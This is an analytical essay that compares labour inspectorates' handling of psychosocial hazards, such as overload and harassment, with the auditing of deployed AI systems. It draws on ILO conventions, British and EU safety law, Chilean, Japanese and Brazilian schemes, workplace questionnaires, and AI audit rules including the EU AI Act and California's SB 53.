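# Labour inspection of psychosocial hazards as a model for auditing deployed AI systems

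## What labour inspectorates and AI auditors do

A labour inspectorate is a public authority that enters workplaces, checks whether employers comply with labour or safety law, and can order changes. Most countries have one. Many now enforce laws on overload, harassment and other hazards that arise from how an employer organises work, as well as laws on machinery and chemicals. An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the organisation responsible for it, against a stated standard. AI auditing is much newer than labour inspection, and a few jurisdictions now require audits of systems already in use.

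Labour inspectors who check for work overload face some of the same problems as AI auditors. The harm they look for is spread thinly over many people and seldom leaves a visible trace, the firm under inspection holds most of the evidence, and there are far fewer inspectors than things to inspect. Labour inspectorates have dealt with these problems for longer, so AI auditors looking for methods to borrow would naturally start with theirs.

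### The powers of a labour inspector

The common international standard for labour inspection in industry and commerce is the *Labour Inspection Convention, 1947*, also cited as Convention 81. It is a treaty of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. It came into force in 1950, and 145 states had ratified it by May 2016, though not the United States or China.

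Article 3 requires inspectorates to enforce the law on working conditions and to advise employers and workers on how to comply. Inspectors must also tell the government about abuses that existing law does not cover.

A labour inspector with credentials may enter any workplace liable to inspection, without notice, at any hour of the day or night. Once inside, the inspector may carry out any test or enquiry they consider necessary, question the employer or staff in private, and take samples for analysis. The inspector may also demand and copy documents, but the express power covers only records that the law requires the employer to keep.

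Under Article 13, inspectors may order alterations within a set time, or immediate measures where danger is imminent, subject to any right of appeal. The drafters of 1947 plainly had machinery in mind. Inspectors may act on defects in "plant, layout or working methods", but the clause on timed orders mentions only alterations to the installation or plant. An order to reorganise somebody's workload therefore has a firmer legal basis in national law than in the convention.

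Other articles protect the inspector's independence and the people who talk to inspectors. Inspectors must be public officials with secure jobs and no financial interest in the firms they visit. They may see trade secrets but must keep them, even after leaving the service. They must also keep the source of any complaint confidential and may not hint to the employer that a complaint led to the visit. That rule can only work if inspectorates make proactive visits, which they plan themselves, as well as reactive ones, which follow a complaint or an incident, because if every visit followed a complaint, any visit would expose the complainant.

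### From detailed rules to general duties

Britain had factory inspectors from 1833, and for well over a century they enforced detailed rules. The historian Esbester (2014) explains in *The Health and Safety at Work Act, 40 years on* that the law specified even the size of the guards on particular machines. In May 1970 the employment secretary, Barbara Castle, appointed a committee under Lord Robens, chairman of the National Coal Board, to review the whole system.

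The Robens report, *Safety and Health at Work* (1972), began with the complaint that there was too much law. The committee counted nine groups of statutes, nearly 500 sets of subordinate rules and seven inspectorates in England alone, yet the law did not cover some five million workers. Much of it was also out of date. Regulations from 1921 governed a way of making lead compounds that nobody used any more, and the rules for chemical works dated from 1922, before modern petrochemical plants existed. Given the pace of technological change, the committee thought that keeping the law current was "an endless and increasingly hopeless task". In *Why Robens?* (2022), the former regulator Ashton cites the committee's figures that a new regulation took five years on average from first draft to publication, and that one took fifteen.

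Robens and his colleagues also objected that the rules dealt mostly with physical things such as guards, lighting and ventilation, although most accidents did not come from breaking the rules. This objection bears more directly on psychosocial hazards. In 1966 factory inspectors had watched 140 construction sites for six months and recorded 270 reportable accidents, of which they could attribute only 50 to clear breaches. The committee wanted the law to attend to training, consultation and the influence of work systems on how people behave. It was thinking of accidents and industrial disease rather than stress, but it had shifted attention from machinery to how work was organised.

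The committee also rejected hiring more inspectors as the remedy. Because the country had hundreds of thousands of workplaces, it called much more frequent visits "manifestly impracticable". It wanted those who create the risks to take the main responsibility for controlling them, while the state set the framework and punished flagrant offences.

Parliament adopted most of this in the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare at work of all employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". This makes the employer the duty holder, the person or firm legally responsible for preventing harm. The duty holder has to work out which guards to fit and what hours to allow, because the Act does not list them. It usually records this work in a risk assessment, its own written account of the hazards, who may be harmed and the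 measures to be taken. Rules that make firms plan for and manage their own risks in this way are called management-based regulation, and AI law now uses them too.

Inspectors kept strong powers under the new system. Section 20 of the 1974 Act gives them powers to investigate, and section 21 lets them serve an improvement notice, a legally binding order to correct a breach by a set date.

The approach's weakness showed early. The Act required employers to write a safety policy, and firms asked the new regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), for a template. *Unravelling the maze* (Myers, 2022), an account by former HSE staff, reports that the regulator at first refused because it believed the value lay in the thinking, not the document. The HSE later gave way and published guidance aimed mainly at smaller firms. Trade unions had already asked the Robens committee for more inspectors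 and higher fines, and the Labour peer Lady Summerskill had predicted that irresponsible employers would rejoice at the committee's report.

Esbester, who defends the Act, notes that deaths at work fell from 2.9 per 100,000 workers in 1974 to 0.4 in 2012–13, after allowing for changes in the economy. This large fall continued an earlier one. The Robens committee reported that the death rate in factories fell from 17.5 per 100,000 in the first decade of the twentieth century to 4.5 in the 1960s, all under the detailed rules it wanted to replace. The trend is therefore consistent with the Act having worked, but cannot prove it.

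### Psychosocial hazards

A psychosocial hazard is a feature of how work is designed, managed or socially organised that can cause psychological or physical harm. The ILO's training module for inspectors, *Ensuring compliance with legislation on psychosocial risks*, lists dozens. A call-centre worker may be given more calls in a shift than anyone could answer. A warehouse worker may have no say over the order or speed of tasks. A clerk's supervisor may withhold information and repeatedly set impossible deadlines, which the international standard ISO 45003 counts as bullying. The standard also includes the misuse of digital surveillance, so some psychosocial hazards already come from software.

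Hazard, exposure and outcome are distinct. In the call centre, the hazard is a staffing plan that provides too few people for the expected calls. Exposure describes who works under that plan, for how long and how intensely. The outcome is the harm that may follow, such as anxiety, depression or heart disease. Stress is also an outcome. The ILO module states that it is the main consequence of exposure and not itself a hazard, although people often speak as if it were one.

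The distinction matters in law because an employer controls the staffing plan but not everything that makes an employee ill. Belgian law limits psychosocial risk to elements of work over which the employer has an influence and which "objectively involve a danger". This excludes a worker's divorce, as well as complaints with no objective danger behind them. Hazards and outcomes can be hard to separate in practice. The module classes harassment as both a hazard and a consequence of other hazards, and describes how stress and violence can feed each other. Still, recognising hazards may allow an inspectorate to act before harm occurs, which it cannot do if it acts only on outcomes.

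### What an AI audit examines

*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023), a review of the field, defines auditing as a structured process for assessing an entity's past or present behaviour against predefined standards, regulations or norms. It separates technology audits, which examine what a system outputs for different inputs, from process audits, which examine how a company governs its systems and controls their quality. Labour inspection has the same division, since inspectors can check whether a firm manages its risks properly or examine the working conditions directly.

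More than one firm is usually responsible for an AI system. The provider develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it in its own activity. For example, a software company that sells a program for ranking job applicants is the provider, and a supermarket chain that uses the program to hire cashiers is the deployer. Either firm may be a duty holder, and each has evidence that the other lacks.

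A post-deployment audit is an independent examination of an AI system, and of how its risks are managed, after it has come into use. Tests before release are not enough, according to Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, because the data a system meets can drift, users change their behaviour in response to it, and people find uses that nobody planned. Following a classification by the US standards institute NIST, they distinguish six types:

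- Functional audits check whether the system still performs as intended.
- Operational audits cover the surrounding machinery, such as data collection, logging and uptime.
- Audits of human–AI interaction look at how people understand, trust and act on the output.
- Safety and security audits test resistance to misuse and attack.
- Compliance audits compare the system with law and company policy.
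- Large-scale impact audits look for harm across whole populations.

Psychosocial inspection most resembles audits of human–AI interaction and of large-scale impact, where harm arises between people and a system over time. These audits are among the least developed. Vadlamani and colleagues find no good benchmarks for human–AI interaction and no obvious place to start.

Even an audit with sound measurements can be inconclusive if people disagree about the standard. The news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, and reported that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that its scores met another definition of fairness, under which a given score means the same likelihood of reoffending in every group. More data would not have resolved the dispute, because the two sides were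 using different definitions of fairness.

### Who audits deployed systems, and on what footing

| Auditor | What the auditor can usually see | Footing |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's or deployer's own staff | Everything the firm holds, including model internals | Mostly voluntary, or part of a duty of self-assessment |
| Private auditors whom the firm engages | Documents, and tests under controlled access | Contract; statute in some places |
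| Public authorities | Documents and logs, sometimes model internals | Statute |
| Researchers, journalists and campaign groups | Inputs and outputs only | No mandate as a rule |
| Users | What happens to them | None |

One of the best-known mandates is New York City's Local Law 144, which since July 2023 has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, with a public summary. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law imposes no legal obligation when an audit finds a disparity. By contrast, a British labour inspector who found a comparable breach in a workplace could serve an improvement notice.

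Since 2024, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users. The EU's AI Act covers more kinds of systems but relies less on outside auditors. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes the Act's obligations for high-risk systems as predominantly self-regulatory. National market surveillance authorities supplement the firms' own checks. They check products, including AI systems, once they are on the market, and are the closest equivalent to a labour inspectorate in EU AI law.

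Some public authorities audit under older powers. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, audits organisations case by case, at their request or when the Commissioner thinks it necessary. *AI auditing* (2024) found that regulators' audits tend to be procedural rather than substantive, which in inspection terms means they mostly check processes and do little direct testing.

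Elsewhere audits are voluntary, and the firm often sets the terms. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, describe how the hiring-software seller HireVue commissioned an audit of its own product, controlled the scope and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the result. They warn that when a firm chooses and pays its auditor and decides what the auditor may see, a "third-party" audit may differ from an internal one only in name.

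Auditors without a mandate use other techniques. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes "sock puppet" audits, in which a program poses as an ordinary user to see how a platform treats it, and "sociotechnical" audits, which study people and the algorithm together. This work carries legal risk, and Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying how it delivered advertisements. Convention 81, by contrast, requires states to penalise anyone who obstructs a labour inspector.

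The rules on trade secrets differ in a similar way. The section on risk assessments in California's privacy law does not require businesses to divulge trade secrets. Under Convention 81, inspectors may see trade secrets but face penalties for revealing them. AI law could adopt that approach without new technology, though it suits public officials better than private auditors, who may also work for the firm's competitors.

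### Earlier comparisons with workplace safety

Mökander makes the most explicit comparison, tracing safety audits to the factories of nineteenth-century Britain and drawing several lessons for AI. Safety auditors combine tools such as checklists and interviews, so AI auditors should not expect one method to suffice. An audit is only as strong as the institution behind it, and AI auditing does not yet have institutions as strong as those behind safety audits. Most accidents with engineered systems come from faulty requirements or handling rather than broken components, so auditors must examine the organisation's culture as well as the product. Mökander also acknowledges that audits reduce accidents without eliminating them, that they can become box-ticking that creates false confidence, and that auditors who depend on the firm's cooperation struggle to get evidence.

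These lessons are sensible, but Mökander groups voluntary auditors, such as those of the British Safety Council, with state inspectors. Dependence on cooperation is a much greater problem for a voluntary auditor than for an official who may enter unannounced at night. His account is also about accidents, which are easier to count than the effects of overload.

Other comparisons leave out labour inspection. Raji and colleagues describe thirteen audit schemes, from organic food labels to clinical trials. The closest to a labour inspectorate is the inspection of American nursing homes, where public officials visit, read clinical records and interview people. Raji and colleagues found that all thirteen schemes gave auditors some access to confidential information, which AI auditors often lack. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine high-risk regimes, mostly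 American, including aviation, nuclear security and medical software. It recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests of advanced models, and says private auditors under public oversight could do much of the governance checking. The regulators in *AI auditing* do roughly the reverse. Stein and colleagues did not measure whether any of the nine regimes worked, so their advice rests on which arrangements industries have adopted.

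*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a safety engineering paper, treats audits, accident investigations and reporting systems as sources of feedback for redesigning a system in use. This gives a reason to audit AI systems after deployment, but the paper does not propose an inspectorate to carry out the audits.

The Australian regulator SafeWork NSW developed a scorecard for the risks of AI at work. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on military teams that use AI, reports the view that such risks may not be visible or physical and are more likely to be psychosocial. The scorecard treats AI as one more hazard for an employer to manage, and does not offer inspection as a model for auditing AI in general. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) applies the idea of psychosocial risk to chatbots. It measures risk factors in a chatbot's replies because a monitoring system can observe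 those during a conversation but cannot observe the harm. Inspectors look at workloads before illness appears for a similar reason, but the paper proposes only a measuring tool, not an institution to use it.

None of these works proposes the inspection of psychosocial hazards as the model for auditing deployed AI, and no other published work appears to do so. The comparison therefore has to be pieced together. A method that works for one problem may not work for a similar one, and Mökander warns that analogies can bring assumptions from one field into another. The test for each method is whether the conditions that make it work in labour inspection also hold for AI.

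Complaints help a labour inspectorate decide where to inspect because workers generally know that they are overloaded and who employs them. Raji and colleagues observe that organisations rarely disclose their use of algorithms, and that people who suspect harm often lack the evidence or the vocabulary to report it. A rejected job applicant, for example, may never learn that a program ranked the applications. A complaints line copied from labour inspection would miss many such people unless the law also required deployers to tell them that a system was judging them.

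## The duty to assess one's own risks

Under the approach Robens recommended, employers examine their own risks before any inspector arrives. An employer with 300 people in a call centre must work out what could harm them, act on it, consult them about it and keep a written record. An inspector who visits for a day could hardly work out from scratch how the employer organises the work, but can compare the risk assessment's account of staffing with the length of the call queue and ask a few operators whether the description matches their experience.

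The duty to assess risks also changes what an inspectorate has to prove. An inspectorate needs medical evidence to prove that overload caused one operator's depression, and might still fail. It can much more easily prove that the employer never assessed workload, which is itself a breach. The duty also gives employers a legal reason to assess their risks even if no inspector has ever visited them.

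### The steps under the Framework Directive

The European Union adopted this arrangement for all its member states in 1989, in Directive 89/391, usually called the Framework Directive. A directive binds governments, which must turn it into national law. Article 5 makes the employer responsible for workers' safety and health "in every aspect related to the work", and later articles set out how the employer is to meet that responsibility:

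1. The employer avoids the risks it can avoid and evaluates the rest (Article 6).
2. It chooses measures in an order of preference. It should combat risks at source, adapt the work to the individual, and put collective protection before individual protection (Article 6).
3. It keeps an assessment of the risks, including those facing particularly exposed groups, and decides on protective measures. It also lists accidents that kept a worker off for more than three working days (Article 9).
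4. It consults workers or their representatives in advance on measures that may substantially affect safety and health, and lets them make proposals (Article 11). Article 6 separately requires consultation when the employer plans to introduce new technologies.
5. It adjusts the measures when circumstances change (Article 6).

Article 11 also lets workers appeal to the inspectorate if they think the employer's measures are inadequate, and lets their representatives speak to the inspector during a visit. The inspector can therefore compare the employer's account with the workers'.

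The directive does not mention stress or psychosocial risks, but its general terms cover them. An employer's prevention policy must address the organisation of work and social relationships, and employers must adapt work to the individual, which includes relieving monotony and a fixed pace. In 2001, in a case against Italy, the European Court of Justice held that employers must evaluate all risks, and that these risks change as working conditions and research develop. National laws still differ in how explicitly they deal with psychosocial hazards. EUROGIP's *Prevention of Psychosocial Risks at Work* (2026), a French review of the law in twelve countries, found no single legal definition of psychosocial risk.

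The directive lets employers choose their method. A firm may interview staff, hand out a questionnaire, study sick leave or hire a consultant. Governments may also require less documentation from small firms. The free choice of method suits a law that covers both farms and banks, but it makes a poor assessment hard to distinguish from an unusual one. Chile, Japan and Brazil have each restricted that choice in a different way.

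### Three stricter designs

Chile requires employers to assess psychosocial hazards with a specific questionnaire. A health ministry protocol has governed how employers monitor these hazards since 2013, and since January 2023 the required questionnaire has been CEAL-SM/SUSESO, which the social security regulator adapted from a Danish one. Workplaces with ten or more workers must repeat it every two years. The questions cover twelve dimensions of work, including workload, emotional demands, quality of leadership, and violence and harassment. Workers answer anonymously, a committee with equal numbers of worker and employer representatives runs the survey, and at least 60 per cent of the staff must take part.

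The answers produce a risk level for the whole workplace. Staff then meet in discussion groups to explain the scores and suggest measures. If the score is high, the insurer that covers the employer for work accidents and occupational disease also enrols the workplace in a surveillance programme, prescribes measures and follows up on them. A recognised case of mental illness caused by work can have the same effect.

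A bad score therefore means the employer can no longer choose whether to act, which gives the employer a reason to want a good one. Anonymity, the minimum turnout and the joint committee make it harder to pressure staff, though a manager can still let them know which answers would be welcome. The design also depends on the questionnaire measuring what it should.

Japan controls more carefully who sees the answers. Since December 2015, its Industrial Safety and Health Act has required workplaces with 50 or more workers to offer a yearly stress check, and a 2025 amendment extends the duty to smaller workplaces by 2028. The government recommends a 57-item questionnaire on working conditions, symptoms of stress and support from others. A doctor, public health nurse or other qualified person without power over hiring and firing carries out the check. The examiner sends the result directly to the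 worker, and the employer may see it only with the worker's consent.

A worker with a high stress score may ask for an interview with a doctor. The employer must arrange it, hear the doctor's opinion and, where necessary, shorten the worker's hours or change their duties. The employer may not punish the worker for asking, but the request reveals that the score was high, so a worker who distrusts the employer has good reason not to make it.

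The privacy rules should make answers more candid, but the compulsory part of the Japanese scheme deals with one worker at a time. If 30 people in a department of 40 have too much work, each may receive a private letter about it while the staffing plan stays the same. Analysing the results by department would expose the problem, but the law only requires employers to try to do this. For groups of fewer than ten, the employer generally cannot see even the combined result unless every member agrees. The Japanese scheme selects people mainly by outcome, whereas the Chilean one rates workplaces mainly by exposure.

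In 2024, Brazil's labour ministry amended NR-1, its general standard on managing occupational risks, to include psychosocial factors by name, but it prescribes no questionnaire for assessing them. *Informe Estrategico* (2026), a summary of the ministry's manual by the industry federation Findes, explains that firms must enter these risks in their risk inventory where they exist, strengthen controls, train managers and keep evidence of continuing management for inspectors to see. SIMEC (2026), another industry body, quotes the clause on judging how likely harm is, which requires employers to consider the demands of the work and how well existing measures function, so a bank with no recorded case of burnout must still examine its sales targets.

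The amended standard took effect on 26 May 2026, a year later than planned, and its enforcement stopped almost at once. Jornal de Brasília's *Justiça impede multas da NR-1 por saúde mental nas empresas* (2026) reports that the ministry had decided to make only advisory visits for the first 90 days, and that a court order protected firms linked to the São Paulo industry federation from fines. In late June, Justice André Mendonça of the Supreme Court suspended fines and other sanctions for 90 days (CBIC, *Radar Trabalhista*, 2026). The full court upheld his decision unanimously in August. Grandi's *Mendonça mantém suspensão de multas a empresas que descumprirem NR-1* (2026) reports that Mendonça added another 90 days on 24 September, which extends the suspension to late December.

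Employers must still identify, assess and manage overload, harassment and excessive pressure, but inspectors cannot fine them for failing to do so based on the disputed clauses alone. In October Mendonça paused the court cases for 60 days while a government legal office collects comments (Mendes, 2026, *Mendonça suspende ações sobre NR-1 no STF por 60 dias*). Later that month the ministry published a proposal, open for comment until December, that describes psychosocial risk in more detail and links it to the ergonomics standard (Mendes, 2026, *NR-1*).

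A confederation of private schools made the employers' case, arguing that the standard gives neither firms nor inspectors objective criteria for assessing these risks or for deciding when a failure deserves punishment. On assessment, Ministério do Trabalho e Emprego's *Perguntas e respostas sobre o capítulo 1.5 da NR-1* (2026) refers readers to a manual and a separate guide to psychosocial factors. The objection about punishment is harder to answer, because an employer can follow guidance on how to assess risks and still not know which shortcomings will bring a fine. Chilean employers have less cause for that complaint, since their protocol fixes the questionnaire, the turnout and the score at which the insurer becomes involved. It is easier to write a flexible duty than to decide which breaches to punish, and regulators who enforce such duties on AI firms will face the same difficulty.

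### How many employers do it, and how it goes wrong

The main European evidence is ESENER, a survey of workplaces by EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety and health at work. In its 2014 round, about three-quarters of establishments reported regular risk assessments of some kind. Only about a third of those with at least twenty staff had an action plan against work-related stress, so an employer can evidently assess physical and chemical hazards regularly without assessing workload.

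The latest round, in 2024, covered more than 41,000 establishments in 30 countries, according to EU-OSHA's *First findings of the Fourth European Survey of Enterprises*. EU-OSHA's *Prolonged sitting, psychosocial risks and digitalisation top workplace safety and health concerns* reports that employees helped design measures against psychosocial risks in 55 per cent of workplaces, down from 61 per cent in 2019. Risk assessments covered digital technologies in 43 per cent of workplaces, and 34 per cent of establishments linked those technologies to more intense work. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies living and working conditions, concludes from the same survey that many establishments still do not assess psychosocial risks systematically. Its own survey of workers found that 29 per cent were inadequately informed about preventing work-related stress.

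These figures probably make employers look better than they are, because EU-OSHA surveys the person who knows most about health and safety in each establishment, who is often the person responsible for the assessment. The answers about difficulty are also easy to misread. Among workplaces that report psychosocial risk factors, 21 per cent find them harder to manage than other risks, but the share is 38 per cent in Sweden and 37 per cent in Denmark. Both countries have regulated the working environment in detail for decades, so employers there may find these risks harder to manage because they have looked at them more closely.

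Even when a risk assessment exists, it may be too general to guide any decision. A chain may, for example, write one text for all its branches, with an entry such as "stress: medium risk" that could apply to any workplace. The inspector can detect this fairly easily by asking which shifts, teams or tasks the entry refers to.

A more defensible failure is to identify overload correctly but offer workers only a course in resilience. The course costs less than hiring another member of staff and produces a record of attendance. It also reverses the directive's order of preference by protecting individuals against a hazard that the employer could reduce at source. The course may still help a particular worker, but if the assessment proposes nothing else, the staffing plan does not change.

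Other employers choose a sensible measure but never check whether anyone carried it out or whether the workload fell. A proposal before the European Parliament addresses this gap. Agence Europe's *Psychosocial risks at work* reports that the Belgian member Estelle Ceulemans wants a compulsory yearly assessment with a concrete action plan, covering overload, working hours and the right to disconnect. Other members agreed with her findings but warned of the regulatory burden. The European Commission is considering whether to include psychosocial risks in a job quality law it has scheduled for the end of 2026.

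### The corresponding duties for AI

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives providers of high-risk AI systems, such as programs that rank job applicants, a duty much like the employer's. Under Article 9 the provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate them under intended use and foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures against them. It must document this process and repeat it throughout the system's life. The order of preference among measures also resembles the directive's. The provider should first remove or reduce risks through design, then control the risks that remain, and only then rely on information and training for deployers.

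Article 72 also requires post-market monitoring, in which the provider continues to monitor a system after selling it. The provider must write a monitoring plan, collect and analyse data on the system's performance, and use the data to check that the system still complies with the law. The results feed back into the risk assessment under Article 9. Much of the data has to come from deployers, because the provider of a hiring program, for example, does not see what happens to the applicants its customer rejects.

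Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. An employer, by contrast, is responsible for risks in every part of the work. Suppose the supermarket chain from the earlier example tells its managers to reject every applicant below a certain rank without reading the application. The provider can warn against this in the instructions, but the chain, as the deployer, makes the decision.

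A separate provision, Article 27, requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm it could do them, who will oversee it, and what will happen if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must update the assessment when these facts change and notify the market surveillance authority of the results. The duty falls mainly on public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. A town council that ranked job applicants with the program would therefore have to carry out this assessment, while the supermarket chain would not.

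The notification goes further than the Framework Directive, under which an assessment usually stays with the employer until an inspector asks for it. The AI Act is weaker than the Directive on consultation. Article 27 does not require anyone to consult the people affected, and a non-binding recital suggests only that deployers could involve them where appropriate. The Act also requires the EU's AI Office to draw up a template questionnaire to simplify compliance for deployers, a concession like one Britain's HSE eventually made over safety policies.

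California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to far fewer firms. It covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose revenue, with affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, uses outside evaluators, secures its models and responds to incidents. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish its reasons for any material change.

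California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by events such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. A chatbot that slightly worsened the sleep of a million users would fall outside this definition. Psychosocial inspection deals with diffuse harm of this kind, so the Californian framework resembles an employer's risk assessment in form but covers almost none of the same hazards.

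### The case for management-based regulation of AI

*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025), by a legal scholar and a computer scientist, makes the fullest argument for regulating AI in this way. A regulator who writes a fixed rule has to assume that the products it covers are fairly stable and that their problems have known causes. AI systems don't fit that assumption, because they differ in design, training data and use, and they keep changing. Firms also know more about their systems than the regulator does.

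Fixed rules can fail to prevent the harm they address. If a regulator forbids developers to use race as a variable, a model may still learn to use postcodes to discriminate, and the ban may stop the developer from checking whether it does. Uniform performance tests work for a narrow task such as automatic braking, but are much harder to devise for a model that people use for thousands of purposes. Coglianese and Crum would instead require each firm to identify possible failures and harms, set up procedures to address them, monitor the results and keep the plan up to date. They accept fixed rules where the right response is clear, such as requiring a chatbot to refer a user who asks about self-harm to a crisis line.

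The argument is close to the one Robens made, and it is persuasive about what rules cannot do. It does not show that firms will manage their risks well once the law tells them to, and on that question Coglianese and Crum turn to evidence from other industries.

Two studies support the claim that compulsory planning can reduce harm, at least where somebody counts the harm. Lori Bennear followed about 31,000 American plants and found that toxic releases fell further in the 14 states that had required factories to plan how to prevent pollution. A study of safety planning by food producers linked the planning rule for fruit juice to fewer illnesses. Factories report their toxic releases in pounds, and contaminated juice makes people ill within days, but overload and unfair ranking leave no comparable record.

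The juice rule was also stricter than a duty to plan. It required producers to cut the relevant germs by a factor of 100,000, whatever else their plan contained, and this fixed target may explain part of the rule's success.

Coglianese and Crum acknowledge the main objection, which is that without continuing oversight, firms may "go through the motions" when they write their plans. They conclude that regulators or third parties will have to audit the plans, and that the law must specify what information auditors receive. They leave open who should audit and how deeply, but their own example suggests that depth matters. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian at night in Arizona. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never settled on a classification. They suggest that an outside reviewer might have asked for more testing at night. A reviewer who checked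 only that the company had a testing plan would have had no reason to ask.

### Features that guard against paperwork

| Scheme | Who supplies the evidence | What a bad result triggers | Who outside the firm learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 89/391 | The employer, after consulting workers | Measures the employer chooses | An inspector who asks |
| Chile | Workers, anonymously | Surveillance and prescribed measures | The accident insurer |
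| Japan | Each worker, in confidence | A doctor's interview, if the worker asks | The inspectorate, as totals only |
| Brazil's NR-1 | The employer, after consulting workers | An action plan the employer writes | An inspector who asks |
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 72 | The provider, partly from deployers' data | Measures the provider chooses | An authority that asks |
| AI Act, Article 27 | The deployer | Measures the deployer has set out | The market surveillance authority |
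| SB 53 | The developer | Steps in the developer's own framework | The public |

The most useful of these features is probably an automatic consequence for a bad result, because a firm loses nothing by writing a vague assessment if nothing depends on it. Chile has such a consequence, but New York's law on hiring tools does not. An AI law could set a level of disparity, or of upheld complaints, above which an outside examiner must look at the system and order changes. This would work only for countable harms, and firms would have an incentive to adjust whatever the threshold measures.

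Evidence for a firm's risk assessment should come at least partly from people other than its managers. Workers can contradict an assessment that describes a calm office, and their declining role in designing measures across Europe is a worse sign than any fault in the documents. A deployer could survey the staff who use an AI system, or the people it ranks, through an intermediary that shares only group results, as in Japan. Coglianese and Crum similarly recommend channels for reporting harm, modelled on anonymous reporting in American aviation. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 makes the firm's assessment depend on what affected people report.

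Publication costs less than inspection but also does less. A published framework lets outsiders compare a developer's promises with its conduct, and SB 53 imposes civil penalties for breaking those promises. But a promise to test a model "as appropriate" is very hard to break, unlike a promise to test it every week, so the safest framework for a developer is the vaguest one the law allows.

Workplace law partly makes up for the weakness of self-assessment by also imposing a general duty to protect workers. An employer with a flawless assessment is still in breach if it fails to protect them from the workload. Article 9 of the AI Act has a weaker equivalent. It requires the risk remaining after all measures to be acceptable, but the provider first judges what is acceptable. SB 53 has no general duty to keep catastrophic risk below any level, so a developer that faithfully follows a lax framework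 complies with the law.

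## Measuring harms that no instrument reads directly

An employer who has to assess workload needs a way to measure it, and so does an inspector who doubts the employer's assessment. Either of them can measure noise with a meter and count working hours from records. Unclear duties and lack of support depend more on how workers experience them, so researchers usually measure these hazards by asking workers.

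Survey answers depend heavily on the question. The ILO's *Psychospołeczne środowisko pracy* (2026), the Polish edition of its global report on psychosocial hazards, cites a Microsoft survey in which eight in ten office workers said they lacked the time to do their work. It also cites a European survey by Eurofound in which education was the worst sector, with only 12 per cent reporting too little time. The two surveys covered different people and countries, but differences in workload can hardly explain such a wide gap. Researchers have therefore developed standard questionnaires to keep at least the wording the same across workplaces.

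### What the questionnaires ask

The Copenhagen Psychosocial Questionnaire (COPSOQ) dates from 2000 and is now in its third version. Chile adapted it for its compulsory questionnaire. *Impact of Psychosocial Factors on Mental Health and Turnover Intention*, a study of Chinese health workers, describes the middle-length international version, which has 59 questions on 25 dimensions of work. The questions cover demands, the organisation and content of the job, leadership and relationships, the effect of work on the individual, and social capital (roughly, trust and fairness at the workplace). Every national version must include a common core of questions, and each country can add others. The Swedish version has 76.

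Workers answer each question on a five-point scale from "never" to "always", scored from 0 to 100. Someone who answers "sometimes", "often" and "always" to three questions about workload gets 50, 75 and 100, which average to 75. A higher score means more of whatever the scale is named after, so a high score is bad for demands and good for role clarity. Berthelsen, Westerlund and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of the Copenhagen Psychosocial Questionnaire Version III*, treat a difference of 5 to 10 points between groups as the smallest that matters.

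Researchers from four Nordic countries built QPSNordic from questions in 19 older questionnaires. It has 129 questions, 80 of which form 26 scales, according to the Swedish National Data Service's *An instrument to study the psychosocial work environment*. For *Effects of the Labour Inspectorate Authority's regulatory tools*, Finnanger Garshol, Knardahl and colleagues (2022) surveyed Norwegian home care workers using 14 of those scales, including workload, conflicting demands, control over decisions and support from a superior. Each scale score is an average between 1 and 5. The survey also had separate questions on bullying, violence, threats and unwanted sexual attention.

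Britain's Indicator Tool is shorter, with 35 questions about the past six months. Its seven topics are demands, control, support from managers, support from colleagues, relationships, role and change. Workers rate how often statements such as "I can decide when to take a break" are true of them (HSE, 2023). HSE reverses the scoring for statements that describe a problem, so a higher score always means better conditions.

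Averages of this kind lose information about timing. A payroll clerk whose workload is impossible in the last week of each month and easy otherwise may answer "sometimes", and so may a colleague whose workload is slightly heavy all year. The ILO wants risk assessments to consider how long and how often people are exposed and how the exposure accumulates, but a single score shows little of this.

### What counts as a bad score

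An average of 3.1 for demands means little without other averages to compare it with. HSE's spreadsheet makes this comparison and colour-codes the result. An organisation is green on a topic if it scores at or above the 80th percentile of the comparison group, blue from the 50th, amber from the 20th and red below that.

HSE's spreadsheet at first compared an organisation's average with the scores of individuals, because the only data came from a 2004 household survey of about 1,800 workers. Most individuals gave very high scores for role, which covers whether people know what their job requires, so an organisation could average 4.2 out of 5 on role and still be rated red. HSE later replaced these benchmarks with the averages of 136 organisations, according to its manual for the spreadsheet. The new targets were lower, but HSE says it changed them for statistical reasons, not to make them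 easier.

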